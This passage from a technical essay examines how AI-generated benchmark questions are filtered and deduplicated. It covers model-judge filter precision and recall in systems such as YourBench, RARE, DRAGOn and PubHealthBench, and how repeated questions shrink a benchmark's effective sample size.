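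There is indirect evidence that models find such cases harder. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (2025) studies valid answers with incomplete citations and finds that they become more common as the relation between answer and evidence grows more complex. Incomplete citations would not directly cause YourBench to reject a question, because it scores only the citations a generator provides. An item that needs three quotations and has one can still score 100. The bias would arise if generators avoided complex questions or garbled the quotations when they attempted them.

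### Merging similar questions

Generators given the same passage often produce questions about the same fact. YourBench computes an embedding of each remaining question and compares the embeddings by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Two questions are neighbours if their similarity is at least 0.9. DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, then starts a cluster from any question with enough neighbours, adds those neighbours, and goes on to add the neighbours of each new member that also has enough. YourBench keeps one question per cluster.

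Because clusters grow from neighbour to neighbour, two questions in the same cluster may not be very similar. A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. If question B is 26 degrees from question A, and question C is 26 degrees further in the same direction, the similarity of A and C is only 0.62. B can still link A and C into one cluster, although the threshold alone would keep them apart.

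The threshold can also give the wrong result for individual pairs. "How many people does the new Kellan Point ferry hold?" and "How many people did the old Kellan Point ferry hold?" have different answers, but their embeddings would probably be very similar, so YourBench might drop one. The two near-duplicates in the earlier table ask for the same subtraction in quite different words, so both could survive. YourBench compares only the questions, so it cannot use the answer keys to detect that the first pair differs or that the second pair matches.

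YourBench also gives each retained question a weight equal to the size of its cluster. Shashidhar and colleagues reason that a fact which many generated questions ask about is probably salient, so the benchmark should reflect its importance. The weights enter when judge models compare two systems, A and B. For each question *j*, several judges rate the two answers on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive number favours A. They do this with the answers in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first answer. The overall comparison is

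*S*(A, B) = Σ *wⱼvⱼ*

where *vⱼ* is the average rating and *wⱼ* is the weight.

The objection is that the weights restore the repetition that the filter removed. Suppose six of ten generated questions ask about the ferry's capacity and the other four ask about different facts. A system gets only the capacity question wrong, in every wording.

| Version of the set | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
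| All generated questions | 10 | 40% |
| One per cluster, equal weights | 5 | 80% |
| One per cluster, weighted by cluster size | 5 | 40% |

With the weights, the developer pays for fewer model calls but gets the same score as before. The score may even be less reliable. A system that misunderstands one awkward wording among six loses one point in ten when all six are asked, but six points when that wording represents the whole cluster. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted independent questions that would give the same precision, is therefore smaller than the actual number of questions.

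Frequency is also a doubtful measure of importance. Generators with similar training data and the same prompt may all produce questions about the same fact because it is easy to turn into a question, as dates and quantities are. Randomly combining passages also inflates frequency, since a passage that appears in several combinations has more chances to produce the same question. A developer who wants the score to reflect importance would do better to use a log of what people ask, if one exists. Otherwise, weighting questions equally seems safer, because it avoids treating the generators' tendencies as evidence about users.

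### What the human reviewers judged

Shashidhar and colleagues had 20 trained annotators review 2,000 questions written by 26 models. The questions came from Tempora-0325, a collection of recent documents, and had already passed the filters. Three annotators rated each question independently, with access to the passage, the summary, the answer key and the citations. They marked a question as valid if it met all three of these criteria:

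- It was grammatical and unambiguous.
- A reader could answer it definitively from the passage and summary alone, without outside knowledge or unwarranted assumptions.
- It was reasonable and coherent in the context of the document.

By majority vote, annotators judged about 85% of the questions valid. The criteria did not cover whether the answer key was correct. The annotators could see the key, and some may have rejected questions because of an obvious error in it, but the instructions did not require them to check it. The share of questions that are both valid and correctly keyed could therefore be lower than 85%. For instance, if 95% of the valid questions had a correct key, that share would be about 81%.

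The effect of a wrong answer key depends on how the developer scores the systems. In the pairwise comparison, the judges receive the question, both answers, the summary and the passage, but not the key, so a wrong key does not affect their judgments. If the developer instead computes accuracy against the key, each wrong key can distort the score.

The annotators' agreement was 0.71 on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that corrects for agreement by chance:

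AC1 = (*Pₐ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*), with *Pₑ* = 2π(1 − π)

Here *Pₐ* is the observed rate of agreement and π is the average share of "valid" ratings. If π was about 0.8, then *Pₑ* = 0.32, and an AC1 of 0.71 means that two annotators agreed on about 80% of the questions. Two people who each rated 80% of the questions "valid" at random would agree on 68%. Roughly three in ten questions had a dissenting vote. This level of agreement is respectable for a judgement about ambiguity, but the validity ratings are less certain than a single figure of 85% suggests.

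The review also doesn't show how much the filters helped. Annotators judged only questions that had passed, so their 85% figure gives neither the precision nor the recall of the citation check. About 85% of the generated questions may have been valid before filtering. Shashidhar, blogging as sumuk, described the system as "rough around the edges" and conceded that its questions could miss the mark.

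### Validity against diversity

The generators differed in both the validity and the diversity of their questions. Shashidhar and colleagues measured diversity with two quantities based on embeddings. Dispersion is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of questions from one generator. Semantic entropy measures how evenly the questions spread over topic clusters:

entropy = −Σ *pₖ* log₂ *pₖ*

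where *pₖ* is the share of questions in cluster *k*. With 50 clusters, entropy runs from 0, if every question falls into the same cluster, to 5.6, if the questions divide equally. The group combined the two quantities into a diversity score from 0 to 1.

| Generator model | Validity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
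| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.81 | highest of the 26 |

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest validity and the lowest diversity, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B had the highest diversity and lower validity. Shashidhar and colleagues suggest that o3-mini may ask routine questions about facts that are easy to identify. They did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that validity fell slightly for very long questions and answers. If the explanation is right, choosing a generator by validity alone would favour simple factual questions, much as the round trip does.

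DeepSeek V3 did well on both measures, so the tension between them is not a strict trade-off. With only about 77 questions per generator in the sample, each validity figure has a margin of error of several points. The gap between o3-mini and Qwen2.5 32B is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 0.90 and 0.91 is within that margin.

A high diversity score does not rule out extractive bias. Embeddings mostly capture a question's topic, so a hundred questions copying facts about a hundred topics would score as very diverse. The scores are also relative, because YourBench normalised them to the range observed across its models. The diversity score of 0.26 for o3-mini is therefore a comparison with the other generators, and a different selection of models would change it.

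### Reproducing MMLU

Shashidhar and colleagues recreated part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, to test whether generated questions rank models correctly. In an early version of their paper, they generated new questions for seven subjects and tested eight models on both the new and the original questions. They report a rank correlation of 1.00 between the models' average scores, which means that both sets put the models in the same order.

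| Model | Original MMLU | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

These averages, calculated from the published scores for each subject, give a rank correlation of 1.00. The paper's own column of averages has different values for several models and would give 0.93. The perfect agreement in order is partly luck, because the second, third and fourth models are within about half a point of each other on the generated questions, and each average has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The differences between models are less noisy than that because the models answered the same questions, but probably not by enough to make the order reliable.

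Shashidhar and colleagues also pooled all 56 model-subject pairs and found a rank correlation of only 0.30. They suggest that variation between subjects or noise in the individual scores may explain this. The subject scores allow a more definite answer, so the table below shows the eight models' average scores in each subject and the rank correlation between the two sets within that subject.

| Subject | Original MMLU | Generated questions | Rank correlation of the models |
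|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 83.4% | 47.7% | 0.88 |
| World religions | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.93 |
| International law | 79.4% | 77.2% | 0.98 |
| Astronomy | 75.3% | 66.7% | 0.81 |
| Nutrition | 75.3% | 77.7% | 0.93 |
| Anatomy | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.93 |
| Virology | 51.4% | 57.8% | 0.92 |

Within each subject, the generated questions rank the models much as the originals do, but the relative difficulty of the subjects changes. The two easiest subjects in the original are the two hardest in the generated version. Pooling the pairs lowers the correlation because it mixes the stable order of the models with the changed order of the subjects. Averaging over subjects removes the effect of subject difficulty, because every model faces the same mixture of easy and hard subjects.

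The correlation of 1.00 is evidence that a generated benchmark can correctly rank models of clearly different strength, but the correlation of 0.30 is a reason not to compare raw scores across subjects. On the generated questions, the weakest model, Llama 2 7B, scored 52.1% in nutrition, and the strongest, Qwen2.5 72B, scored the same in social science. If a company generates one test from its safety manual and another from its staff handbook, a lower score on the handbook test doesn't show that its system handles the handbook worse.

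The social science scores also raise doubts about the questions themselves. Seven of the eight models scored between 80% and 92% on the original version, but only 46% to 52% on the generated one. Shashidhar and colleagues describe their questions as harder, although the generated versions of nutrition, anatomy and virology were easier. Faulty questions would also lower the scores and narrow the differences between models. In social science, the gap between Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 72B shrank from 33 points to 18. If faulty questions alone caused this narrowing, and every model matched the answer keys of those questions equally often, about 45% of the questions would be faulty. This figure is only an illustration, because difficult questions or questions about details found only in the source document could have the same effect. Checking the answer keys by hand would help distinguish these explanations.

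A high rank correlation also doesn't show that the generated questions test the intended subject. The eight models ranked in exactly the same order on the generated international law questions as on the original *astronomy* questions, a rank correlation of 1.00. The generated astronomy questions had a correlation of only 0.81 with the original ones, partly because there were just 71 of them, a count implied by their standard errors. When models differ this much in general ability, almost any reasonable test will rank them similarly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also finds high agreement between different benchmarks in its *benchmark correlations* analysis, and uses this to justify a single index of capability.

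In the later version of their paper, Shashidhar and colleagues recreated MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and tested many more models on it. Across 86 models with 400 million to 405 billion parameters, they report Pearson correlations of 0.91 to 0.99. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The larger sample makes a lucky result much less likely, but the models are also easier to tell apart because their sizes span a thousandfold range. Developers more often need to choose between a few systems of similar strength, and they generate a benchmark from their own documents because they suspect that the general ranking may not hold on that material. A fairer test of that use would compare similar systems on generated and human-written questions about the same documents.

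## RARE, DRAGOn and PubHealthBench: how accurate model-based filters are

The citation check in YourBench cannot detect when a real quotation fails to support the answer. Many developers leave that check to a model judge, a language model prompted to assess each item against written criteria. Unlike the model in a round-trip filter, the judge evaluates the item instead of answering the question. Three research groups have compared such evaluations with those of human reviewers.

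### From a criterion to a verdict

Most of these filters work like the one in Roucher's tutorial. The developer writes a prompt for each criterion, and the judge returns either a pass-or-fail verdict or a rating, which a program compares with a threshold. The program then combines the results for all the criteria and keeps or discards the item.

The rule for combining results can matter as much as the threshold. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026), a system for building retrieval tests, discards a question that fails any one of five criteria. *STELLAR-E* (Sordo, Du and colleagues, 2026) averages the ratings on four criteria and requires at least 8 out of 10, so a question rated 10, 10, 10 and 2 passes, even if the 2 is for correctness. To guard against this, the prompt instructs the judge to give failures a very low score, so that they pull down the average.

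Raising the threshold or adding a criterion removes more faulty items but also more sound ones. To measure both effects, people have to label rejected items as well as accepted ones.

### When the correct passage has copies

Cho and Lee built RARE to address a fault in the answer keys of retrieval tests. These tests usually count only one passage as correct, the one the generator used to write the question. Suppose the harbour authority's annual report repeats the sentence about the capacity of the Kellan Point ferry. A retriever that returns the annual report has found the answer, but the test marks it wrong. The question and its written answer are sound, but the answer key leaves out a correct passage.

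Business documents repeat standard wording, so the same fact often appears in more than one passage. Cho and Lee took up to three useful facts from each passage and measured how many also appeared in another passage. The share was 63.2% in the financial reports of six technology companies, 49.7% in patents and 25.1% in US federal law, but only 1.4% in a sample of Wikipedia.

Their remedy is to list every passage that contains the required fact.

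1. A model splits each passage into atomic facts, meaning statements too small to divide further.
2. For each fact chosen for a question, a program finds facts from other passages whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5.
3. A model judge decides whether each candidate states the same fact.
4. The program adds the passages with matching facts to the key.

The low threshold brings in many false candidates, which the judge is supposed to remove. This makes sense because a model can distinguish "holds 60" from "held 95" more reliably than a similarity score can. But if the judge misses a match, the key stays incomplete, and if it accepts a false one, a retriever gets credit for returning the wrong passage. Cho and Lee's human audit covered two other filters but not this judge.

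### The audit of 480 items

The first audited filter decides which facts are fit for questions. A fact has to be complete, useful and about the subject matter rather than the document's structure. The second filter applies the five criteria to the questions:

- The question does not refer to the document's structure.
- It does not give away any of the answer.
- It requires all of the chosen facts and no others.
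- It is clear.
- The facts are enough for a single definite answer.

GPT-5 wrote the questions, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano judged them. Eight language-processing researchers each assessed 60 items using the judge's criteria, and discussed about 17 difficult cases as a group. For each filter, half of the 240 sampled items had passed and half had failed.

| Filter | Rejected and faulty | Rejected but sound | Passed but faulty | Passed and sound |
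|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 69 | 51 | 8 | 112 |
| Questions | 61 | 59 | 12 | 108 |

The fact filter caught 69 of the 77 faulty items, a recall of 89.6%, and the question filter caught 61 of 73, or 83.6%. Precision was much lower, at 57.5% and 50.8%, so about half of the questions the judge rejected were sound. Cho and Lee accept this loss because keeping a faulty question does more harm than discarding a sound one.

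They also report that only 4.2% of the items were false negatives, meaning faulty items that passed. That is 20 of 480 items, but half of the 480 had been rejected and so could not be false negatives. Benchmark users need the share among the items that passed, which is 20 of 240, or 8.3%. For questions alone, it is 12 of 120, or 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 17%. In the invented example of a careful system and a guesser, a faulty share of 6.25% was enough to reverse their ranking.

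Most items had only one human rater, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be the rater's. The published counts combine the five question criteria, so they don't show how well the judge detects unanswerable questions in particular. The judge passed between 92% and 99% of questions on answerability, depending on the collection and the number of facts involved. Far more questions failed because they gave away part of the answer or did not match the chosen facts.

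### Why an even sample does not give the filter's recall

The audit directly estimates the share of rejected items that are faulty and the share of passed items that are faulty. Recall also depends on how many items the filter rejects in the full pool. The researchers sampled equal numbers of passed and rejected items, so the sample doesn't reflect the pool's rejection rate.

The table below applies the question filter's two rates, 50.8% and 10%, to pools of 1,000 questions.

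| Share of the pool rejected | Faulty questions caught | Faulty questions missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 41 | 92 | 31% |
| 50% | 254 | 50 | 84% |
| 80% | 407 | 20 | 95% |

If the filter rejects few items, most items pass, and even a low share of faulty items among them means many misses. A sample with equal numbers of passed and rejected items hides this.

The correction for RARE is small. The fact filter passed about 57% of facts in the three audited collections, which lowers the recall estimate from 89.6% to about 87%. For questions, the generator wrote ten versions from each set of facts, and at least one version passed for 48% of the sets. The pass rate for individual versions cannot be higher than that, so recall for questions is at least about 85%. By the same calculation, the filters reject about 26% of the sound facts and at least 37% of the sound questions. All of these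 estimates are uncertain because the audit was small.

### DRAGOn: precision and recall for good items

*DRAGOn* (Chernogorskii, Averkiev and colleagues, 2025) tests RAG systems on regularly updated Russian news. A model extracts facts from the articles and writes questions about them. Filters then check each question's grammar, whether it mentions the right people and places, and whether small models can answer it without the article. POLLUX, a judge model with 7 billion parameters, rates each remaining item from 0 to 2 on eight criteria. A rating of 1 or more counts as a pass.

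For the audit, DRAGOn drew 532 items at random and had more than three people assess each one. It treated *good* items as the positive class, whereas Cho and Lee treated *faulty* items as positive. Precision in DRAGOn is therefore the share of items accepted by the judge that people also accept, and recall is the share of good items that the judge accepts. In a separate check, three experts reviewed each item in three published sets. The last column gives the range for the share of items they considered good.

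| Criterion | Precision | Recall | Good items in the published sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question grammar | 96% | 99% | 96–99% |
| Question clarity | 99% | 62% | 99–100% |
| Question naturalness | 96% | 52% | 96–98% |
| Passage contains the answer | 94% | 71% | 98–99% |
| Passage is needed for the answer | 93% | 95% | 95–98% |
| Correct answer key | 95% | 82% | 92–96% |
| Only one plausible answer | 85% | 78% | 76–80% |
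| Answer grammar | 91% | 97% | 71–79% |

DRAGOn's profile of high precision and moderate recall appears opposite to RARE's mostly because the two papers define the positive class differently. With sound items as the positive class, the RARE sample gives a precision of 93.3% and a recall of 68.7% for facts, and 90.0% and 64.7% for questions. Both judges accept fairly few faulty items and reject many sound ones.

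Precision can also be high because most of the sampled questions were already good, since a judge that accepted everything would have a precision equal to the share of good questions. If 99% of the sampled questions were clear, a filter with 99% precision on clarity would have discarded 38% of the clear questions without increasing the share that were clear. Precision and recall alone are not enough to rule this out.

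The losses may be larger for the eight criteria together. If an item had to pass all eight and the judge's errors were independent, only about 13% of good items would survive. Errors probably overlap, which would raise the figure, but probably to no more than about half, because recall on naturalness alone is 52%. Chernogorskii and colleagues accept the loss because they can generate as many items as they need.

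The least reassuring result is that 20% to 24% of items in the published sets had another plausible answer in the text. A system that gives one of these other answers can be marked wrong even though it read the article correctly. Chernogorskii and colleagues recommend scoring with a model judge, which helps when a system words the expected answer differently, but helps less when the system names a different person or place and the judge compares that name with the answer key.

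### PubHealthBench: a filter that found little to remove

*Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes PubHealthBench, which the UK Health Security Agency used to test models on official health guidance. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, wrote 15,666 multiple-choice questions with seven options each. An older Llama 3 model of the same size checked them for errors and removed 7.8%, leaving 14,440. The final benchmark has 8,090 questions, after the researchers removed withdrawn guidance and balanced the types of document.

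To test the filter, two experts labelled 150 questions from an early, more error-prone version of the pipeline as valid, ambiguous question, ambiguous options, incorrect answer, or multiple correct answers. They gave the same label to 81% of the questions. Cohen's kappa, which like AC1 corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39, because most questions were valid and chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement. A third expert joined them to settle the disagreements. If specialists differ this often, a judge cannot match their labels perfectly, and the measured error rates are uncertain.

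Harris and colleagues wanted a filter with high recall for faulty questions and were willing to lose many valid ones. They report that it would "in theory" have reduced the error rate on the early questions from about 16% to about 8%, while flagging 44% of them. Those percentages allow a rough reconstruction for 100 questions:

| | Faulty | Valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11.5 | 32.5 | 44 |
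| Kept | 4.5 | 51.5 | 56 |
| All | 16 | 84 | 100 |

On these figures, the filter caught about 72% of the faulty questions but also discarded 39% of the valid ones, and its precision was only 26%.

The filter's recall was almost certainly lower in the final pipeline. Experts reviewed 800 questions from the finished benchmark and judged about 5.5% invalid (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 7.3%). If the same rate applies to all 14,440 retained questions, about 794 faulty ones passed the filter. The filter flagged only 1,226 questions, so even if all of them were faulty, recall was no more than 61%. At the earlier precision of 26%, recall would be about 29%. These figures are approximate because the review used a different definition of validity from the first test, but they show that recall measured on one pool of questions may be a poor guide to recall on another.

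PubHealthBench has fairly few faulty questions, mainly because the question generator improved. Harris and colleagues credit a better prompt and the change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.3, and describe the filter as less critical in the final version. With a precision of 26%, the filter would have lowered the share of faulty questions only from about 7% to 5.5%.

Most of the remaining faults were questions with a second option as good as the official answer. On average, models chose the official answer on about 60% of the invalid questions, but GPT-4.1 chose it on 78.6% and OpenAI's o1 on 66.7%. Including the invalid questions changed the order of these two models. On all 760 reviewed questions used in the model tests, GPT-4.1 came second with 92.2% and o1 third with 91.8%. On the valid questions alone, o1 led GPT-4.1 by 93.3% to 93.0%. Both gaps amount to only two or three questions, so neither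 ranking is reliable.

### How many faulty items remain

Let *u* be the share of faulty items before filtering, *R* the filter's recall for faulty items, and *L* the share of sound items that it loses. The share of faulty items among those it keeps is

residual fault rate = *u*(1 − *R*) / [*u*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *u*)(1 − *L*)]

The denominator is the share of all items that the filter keeps. A filter roughly like the one for questions in RARE, with *R* = 0.85 and *L* = 0.35, would give these results:

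| Faulty before filtering | Kept per 1,000 | Faulty after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 2.5% |
| 30% | 500 | 9.0% |
| 50% | 400 | 18.8% |

A developer therefore cannot judge a benchmark's quality from the filter's accuracy without also knowing how good the generator is. Improving the generator also leaves more sound questions to keep.

The formula also shows that losing sound items does some harm, because it raises the proportion of faulty items among those that remain. At *u* = 0.3, a filter with the same recall that lost no sound items would leave a residual rate of 6.0% instead of 9.0%. Lowering the threshold for rejection is worthwhile only if it removes a larger proportion of the remaining faulty items than of the remaining sound ones.

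The financial loss is small. Cho and Lee spent $660 on 2,418 finished questions, or about 27 cents each, including the cost of the questions they discarded. A developer can easily generate twice as many questions to make up for a strict filter, but it is harder to replace the rejected questions with more of the same kind.

### What discarding does to the mix of questions

Cho and Lee made 300 attempts at each of four levels of complexity, for questions that require one, two, three or four separate facts. The filter left the following numbers for Wikipedia:

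| Facts required | Attempts | Questions kept | Share of the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 214 | 31% |
| 2 | 300 | 175 | 25% |
| 3 | 300 | 159 | 23% |
| 4 | 300 | 140 | 20% |

The set began with equal numbers of one-fact and four-fact questions and ended with about 50% more one-fact questions than four-fact ones. Some of this imbalance is justified, because longer questions more often gave away part of their answer, but some may come from the judge's mistakes. Separate precision figures for simple and complex questions would distinguish the two causes.

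The shift doesn't always occur. In the financial reports, 152 one-fact questions and 153 four-fact questions remained after filtering. When it does occur, developers can correct it by setting a quota for each type, as Chernogorskii and colleagues do by keeping 150 questions in each of four categories. But a quota doesn't stop the filter from removing the harder or more unusual questions within a category. For instance, if a judge mistakes unfamiliar phrasing for unnatural phrasing, the remaining questions will sound more alike, even if the categories are the same size.

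### Testing the evidence by removing it

A developer can also test an item by changing what the model sees. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, built a benchmark of 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents, in which a system must both answer and point to its evidence. They use three tests:

1. **Sufficiency.** A strong model receives the selected evidence without the original document and has to answer correctly.
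2. **Need for the document.** Another model receives the question alone. If it answers correctly, the question is discarded.
3. **Need for each piece of evidence.** A program hides one paragraph, table or image at a time. If the model then fails, that piece counts as crucial. A question with no crucial piece is discarded.

The question of why the operator withdrew the Kellan Point ferry shows why the tests work better together. A model that reads "The operator withdrew it in March 2020" may guess the pandemic, so the item could pass the first test. The model would probably make the same guess without the passage, and the item would then fail the second test. Hiding the sentence would not change the guess either, so the item could fail the third.

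The first test also gives the model a chain of reasoning that links the evidence to the answer. This may help the model reproduce a doubtful answer key, so a correct answer is weaker proof than it seems that the evidence is sufficient. The third test can reject sound questions when evidence is repeated, which is the problem RARE was built to handle. If a paragraph and a table both give the ferry's capacity, the model can answer with either one hidden, so neither counts as crucial and the question is rejected. The model may also fail for an unrelated reason after a piece of evidence is hidden, which would make that piece look crucial when it is not.

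Experts rated 200 finished items on five-point scales, averaging 4.43 for the answers and 4.91 for the evidence. These averages are good, but they don't show what share of the items is faulty. Ma and colleagues had the experts rate only finished items, so the ratings don't measure the tests' precision or recall.

### Rewriting rejected items

The filters above discard an item when it fails. Sordo and colleagues, at Deutsche Bank, try to repair it first. When the judge scores an instruction or answer below 8, a model explains what is wrong and the generator writes a new version, which the judge also scores. The program discards the item only after a fixed number of failed attempts. This method should waste fewer items and might better preserve the mix of questions, since a complex question with one awkward phrase can be reworded instead of discarded.

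Repeated attempts also give faulty items more chances to pass. If a judge wrongly accepts 15% of faulty items, its errors are independent across attempts, and rewriting never fixes the fault, 39% of faulty items would pass within three attempts. Real rewrites will fix some faults, but the generator also receives the judge's objections and may produce a rewrite that passes without correcting the item. A final check by a second judge from another model family, which had no part in the feedback, would be useful. Sordo and colleagues recommend different families for this reason, although they used Google's Gemini models for writing, filtering and scoring.

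STELLAR-E has no source passages, so its judge has no text to check an answer key against. Sordo and colleagues instead compared scores on its questions with scores on Mintaka, a dataset of human-written questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.17 out of 10 on the English human questions and 9.43 on the basic generated ones, so the generated questions were evidently easier. After the group removed similar items and had a model make the instructions harder, the average fell to 8.74.

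The lower score is closer to the human one, but not necessarily for a good reason. The prompt lists "introduce ambiguity or multiple interpretations" as one way to make an instruction harder, so some of the added difficulty may be ambiguity, which other developers use judges to remove. Human reviewers could separate the hard instructions from the ambiguous ones, and Sordo and colleagues propose a human evaluation as future work.

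## Repeated questions across generator models and their effect on a score

A filter that checks items one at a time cannot detect repetition, because every copy of a sound question is also sound. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) measured repetition in a test written by twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model wrote 35 questions, then answered all 420 and graded the other models' answers. The prompt asked for "diverse questions for testing AI capabilities" in five categories and supplied no source text. The researchers kept every question as written, and one of them then read the whole set to look for repeats.

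Eleven questions appeared word for word in the output of two to six models each, for a total of 33 instances. In another 36 clusters, the questions were worded differently but set the same task and had the same answer key. Merging these leaves 346 distinct tasks, so 74 of the 420 questions (18%) were repeats. Six models wrote the puzzle about five machines that make five widgets in five minutes, and five wrote a question about the capital of Australia. Seven questions were versions of how to change a flat tyre. Repeats made up 38% of the reasoning questions and 23% of the factual ones, but only 8% of those on current events and 2% of the creative ones.

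The count of paraphrases depends on one annotator's judgement, but the annotator used a fairly strict definition and did not count questions on the same topic as repeats if they asked for different things.

### Why several generators repeat one another

No model repeated a question word for word. Each generated its 35 questions in a single reply, so its earlier questions were in context, but the other eleven lists were not. Each list was therefore fairly varied but had a lot in common with the others. The models were probably all trained on many copies of the same classic puzzles and trivia, which are an obvious choice when a prompt asks for a reasoning question.

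Generating questions from documents makes the widget puzzle less likely to appear. But generators given the same passage also tend to repeat one another's questions, so YourBench merges similar ones.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models give similar output more broadly. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and compared the embeddings of the answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They warned that combining models may not produce real diversity if the models share training data and methods.

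In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these similarities are hard to interpret. Two answers to one prompt share a topic and a format, so their embeddings are close even when their ideas differ. In their tests, 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, the main threshold in *Artificial Hivemind*. The original pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. The group also labelled ideas without embeddings and found that when 15 models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river.

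The dispute is about how much of the similarity comes from the models and how much from the prompt. Benchmark developers have a problem either way, because their generators usually receive the same prompt and passage. The objection also doesn't affect the Agents-as-Peers counts, because a person found the repeats by reading the questions.

One remedy is to include earlier questions in the generator's prompt. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, generated multiple-choice questions from textbooks and put all accepted questions from a chapter into the prompt for the next one. The prompt prohibited duplicates, including questions that needed the same reasoning as an earlier one but used different numbers or a different scenario.

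An embedding filter still removed 151 questions, or about 7.5% of those that had passed the earlier checks. The share was 13% in corporate finance and 3% in machine learning. Experts then read every question from a random 10% of chapters and found no near-duplicates within a chapter. The filter did not compare questions from different chapters, so the same exercise could remain if two textbooks covered it. Developers who use several generators could give them all one shared list of accepted questions, which would address the main weakness of the twelve separate lists.

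### How much precision repetition costs

Suppose a benchmark has *n* items in clusters of *m* near-duplicates. Each item scores 1 or 0, with variance σ², and the scores of two items in the same cluster have correlation *r*. Scores in different clusters are independent.

The variance of the average score is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *n*². There are *n* variances of σ². Each item also has *m* − 1 partners in its cluster, which gives *n*(*m* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Therefore

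variance of the average = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

The term in square brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people from one neighbourhood. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective number of items:

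effective number = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

For 400 items in clusters of four, with *r* = 0.8, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective number of items is about 118. If a system's accuracy is 80%, σ² = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error would be 2.0 percentage points with 400 independent items, but with these clusters it is 3.7. The 95% confidence interval widens from about ±3.9 to ±7.2 points.

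| Correlation within clusters | Effective number of items | Standard error at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 2.0 points |
| 0.28 | 217 | 2.7 points |
| 0.8 | 118 | 3.7 points |
| 1 | 100 | 4.0 points |

Deleting the duplicates leaves 100 items and a standard error of 4.0 points, slightly worse than before, because a system's answers to four wordings contain a little more information than its answer to one. The developer would save three quarters of the cost of running the test and have an accurate item count, but would need to replace the 300 deleted items with distinct ones to bring the standard error back to 2.0 points.

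The Agents-as-Peers set also has clusters of unequal size. If a model always gets all copies of a task right or all of them wrong, the 420 questions are equivalent to at most about 260 independent ones. This is fewer than the 346 distinct tasks because some tasks appear six or seven times and so carry more weight in the score.

The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives figures that allow a rough check. MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. When Miller treated the ten versions of each problem as a cluster, the standard error on results from Anthropic's models was 1.88 times as large. This implies a design effect of 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28, the value in the second row of the table. Paraphrases in one language should correlate more strongly than translations, since a model may solve a problem in English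 and fail in Swahili. The true value for near-duplicates may well lie between 0.28 and 0.8.

A developer who knows which items belong together does not have to guess *r*. Miller recommends the clustered standard error:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores on two items, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. If a system tends to get both items in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

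Results on questions that aren't near-duplicates can still be correlated, because a system that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, a set of school reading exams, it was only 1.10 times the ordinary one. Developers who generate several questions from each passage should therefore cluster standard errors by passage, even after removing repeats.

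For *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a program to turn 118 expert rules for maintaining industrial equipment into 5,180 questions that ask for the right repair or inspection, about 44 per rule. When they treated the rule as the unit of analysis, the leaderboard's confidence intervals became 3.2 times wider, with the average half-width rising from 1.3 points to 4.1. The 5,180 questions therefore give about as much precision as 500 independent ones.

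Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the two most accurate models on these questions. If they were equally good, a gap as large as the observed one would occur 15% of the time under a question-level test, but 51% of the time under a rule-level test. No two of the four closest models differed significantly at the rule level.

De Silva and colleagues also report a much lower effective number of about 130, based on a correlation of 0.90 within rules. That correlation does not fit their other results. The standard deviation of accuracy between rules was 0.22, which implies a correlation of about 0.24 at 75% accuracy and agrees well with the intervals.

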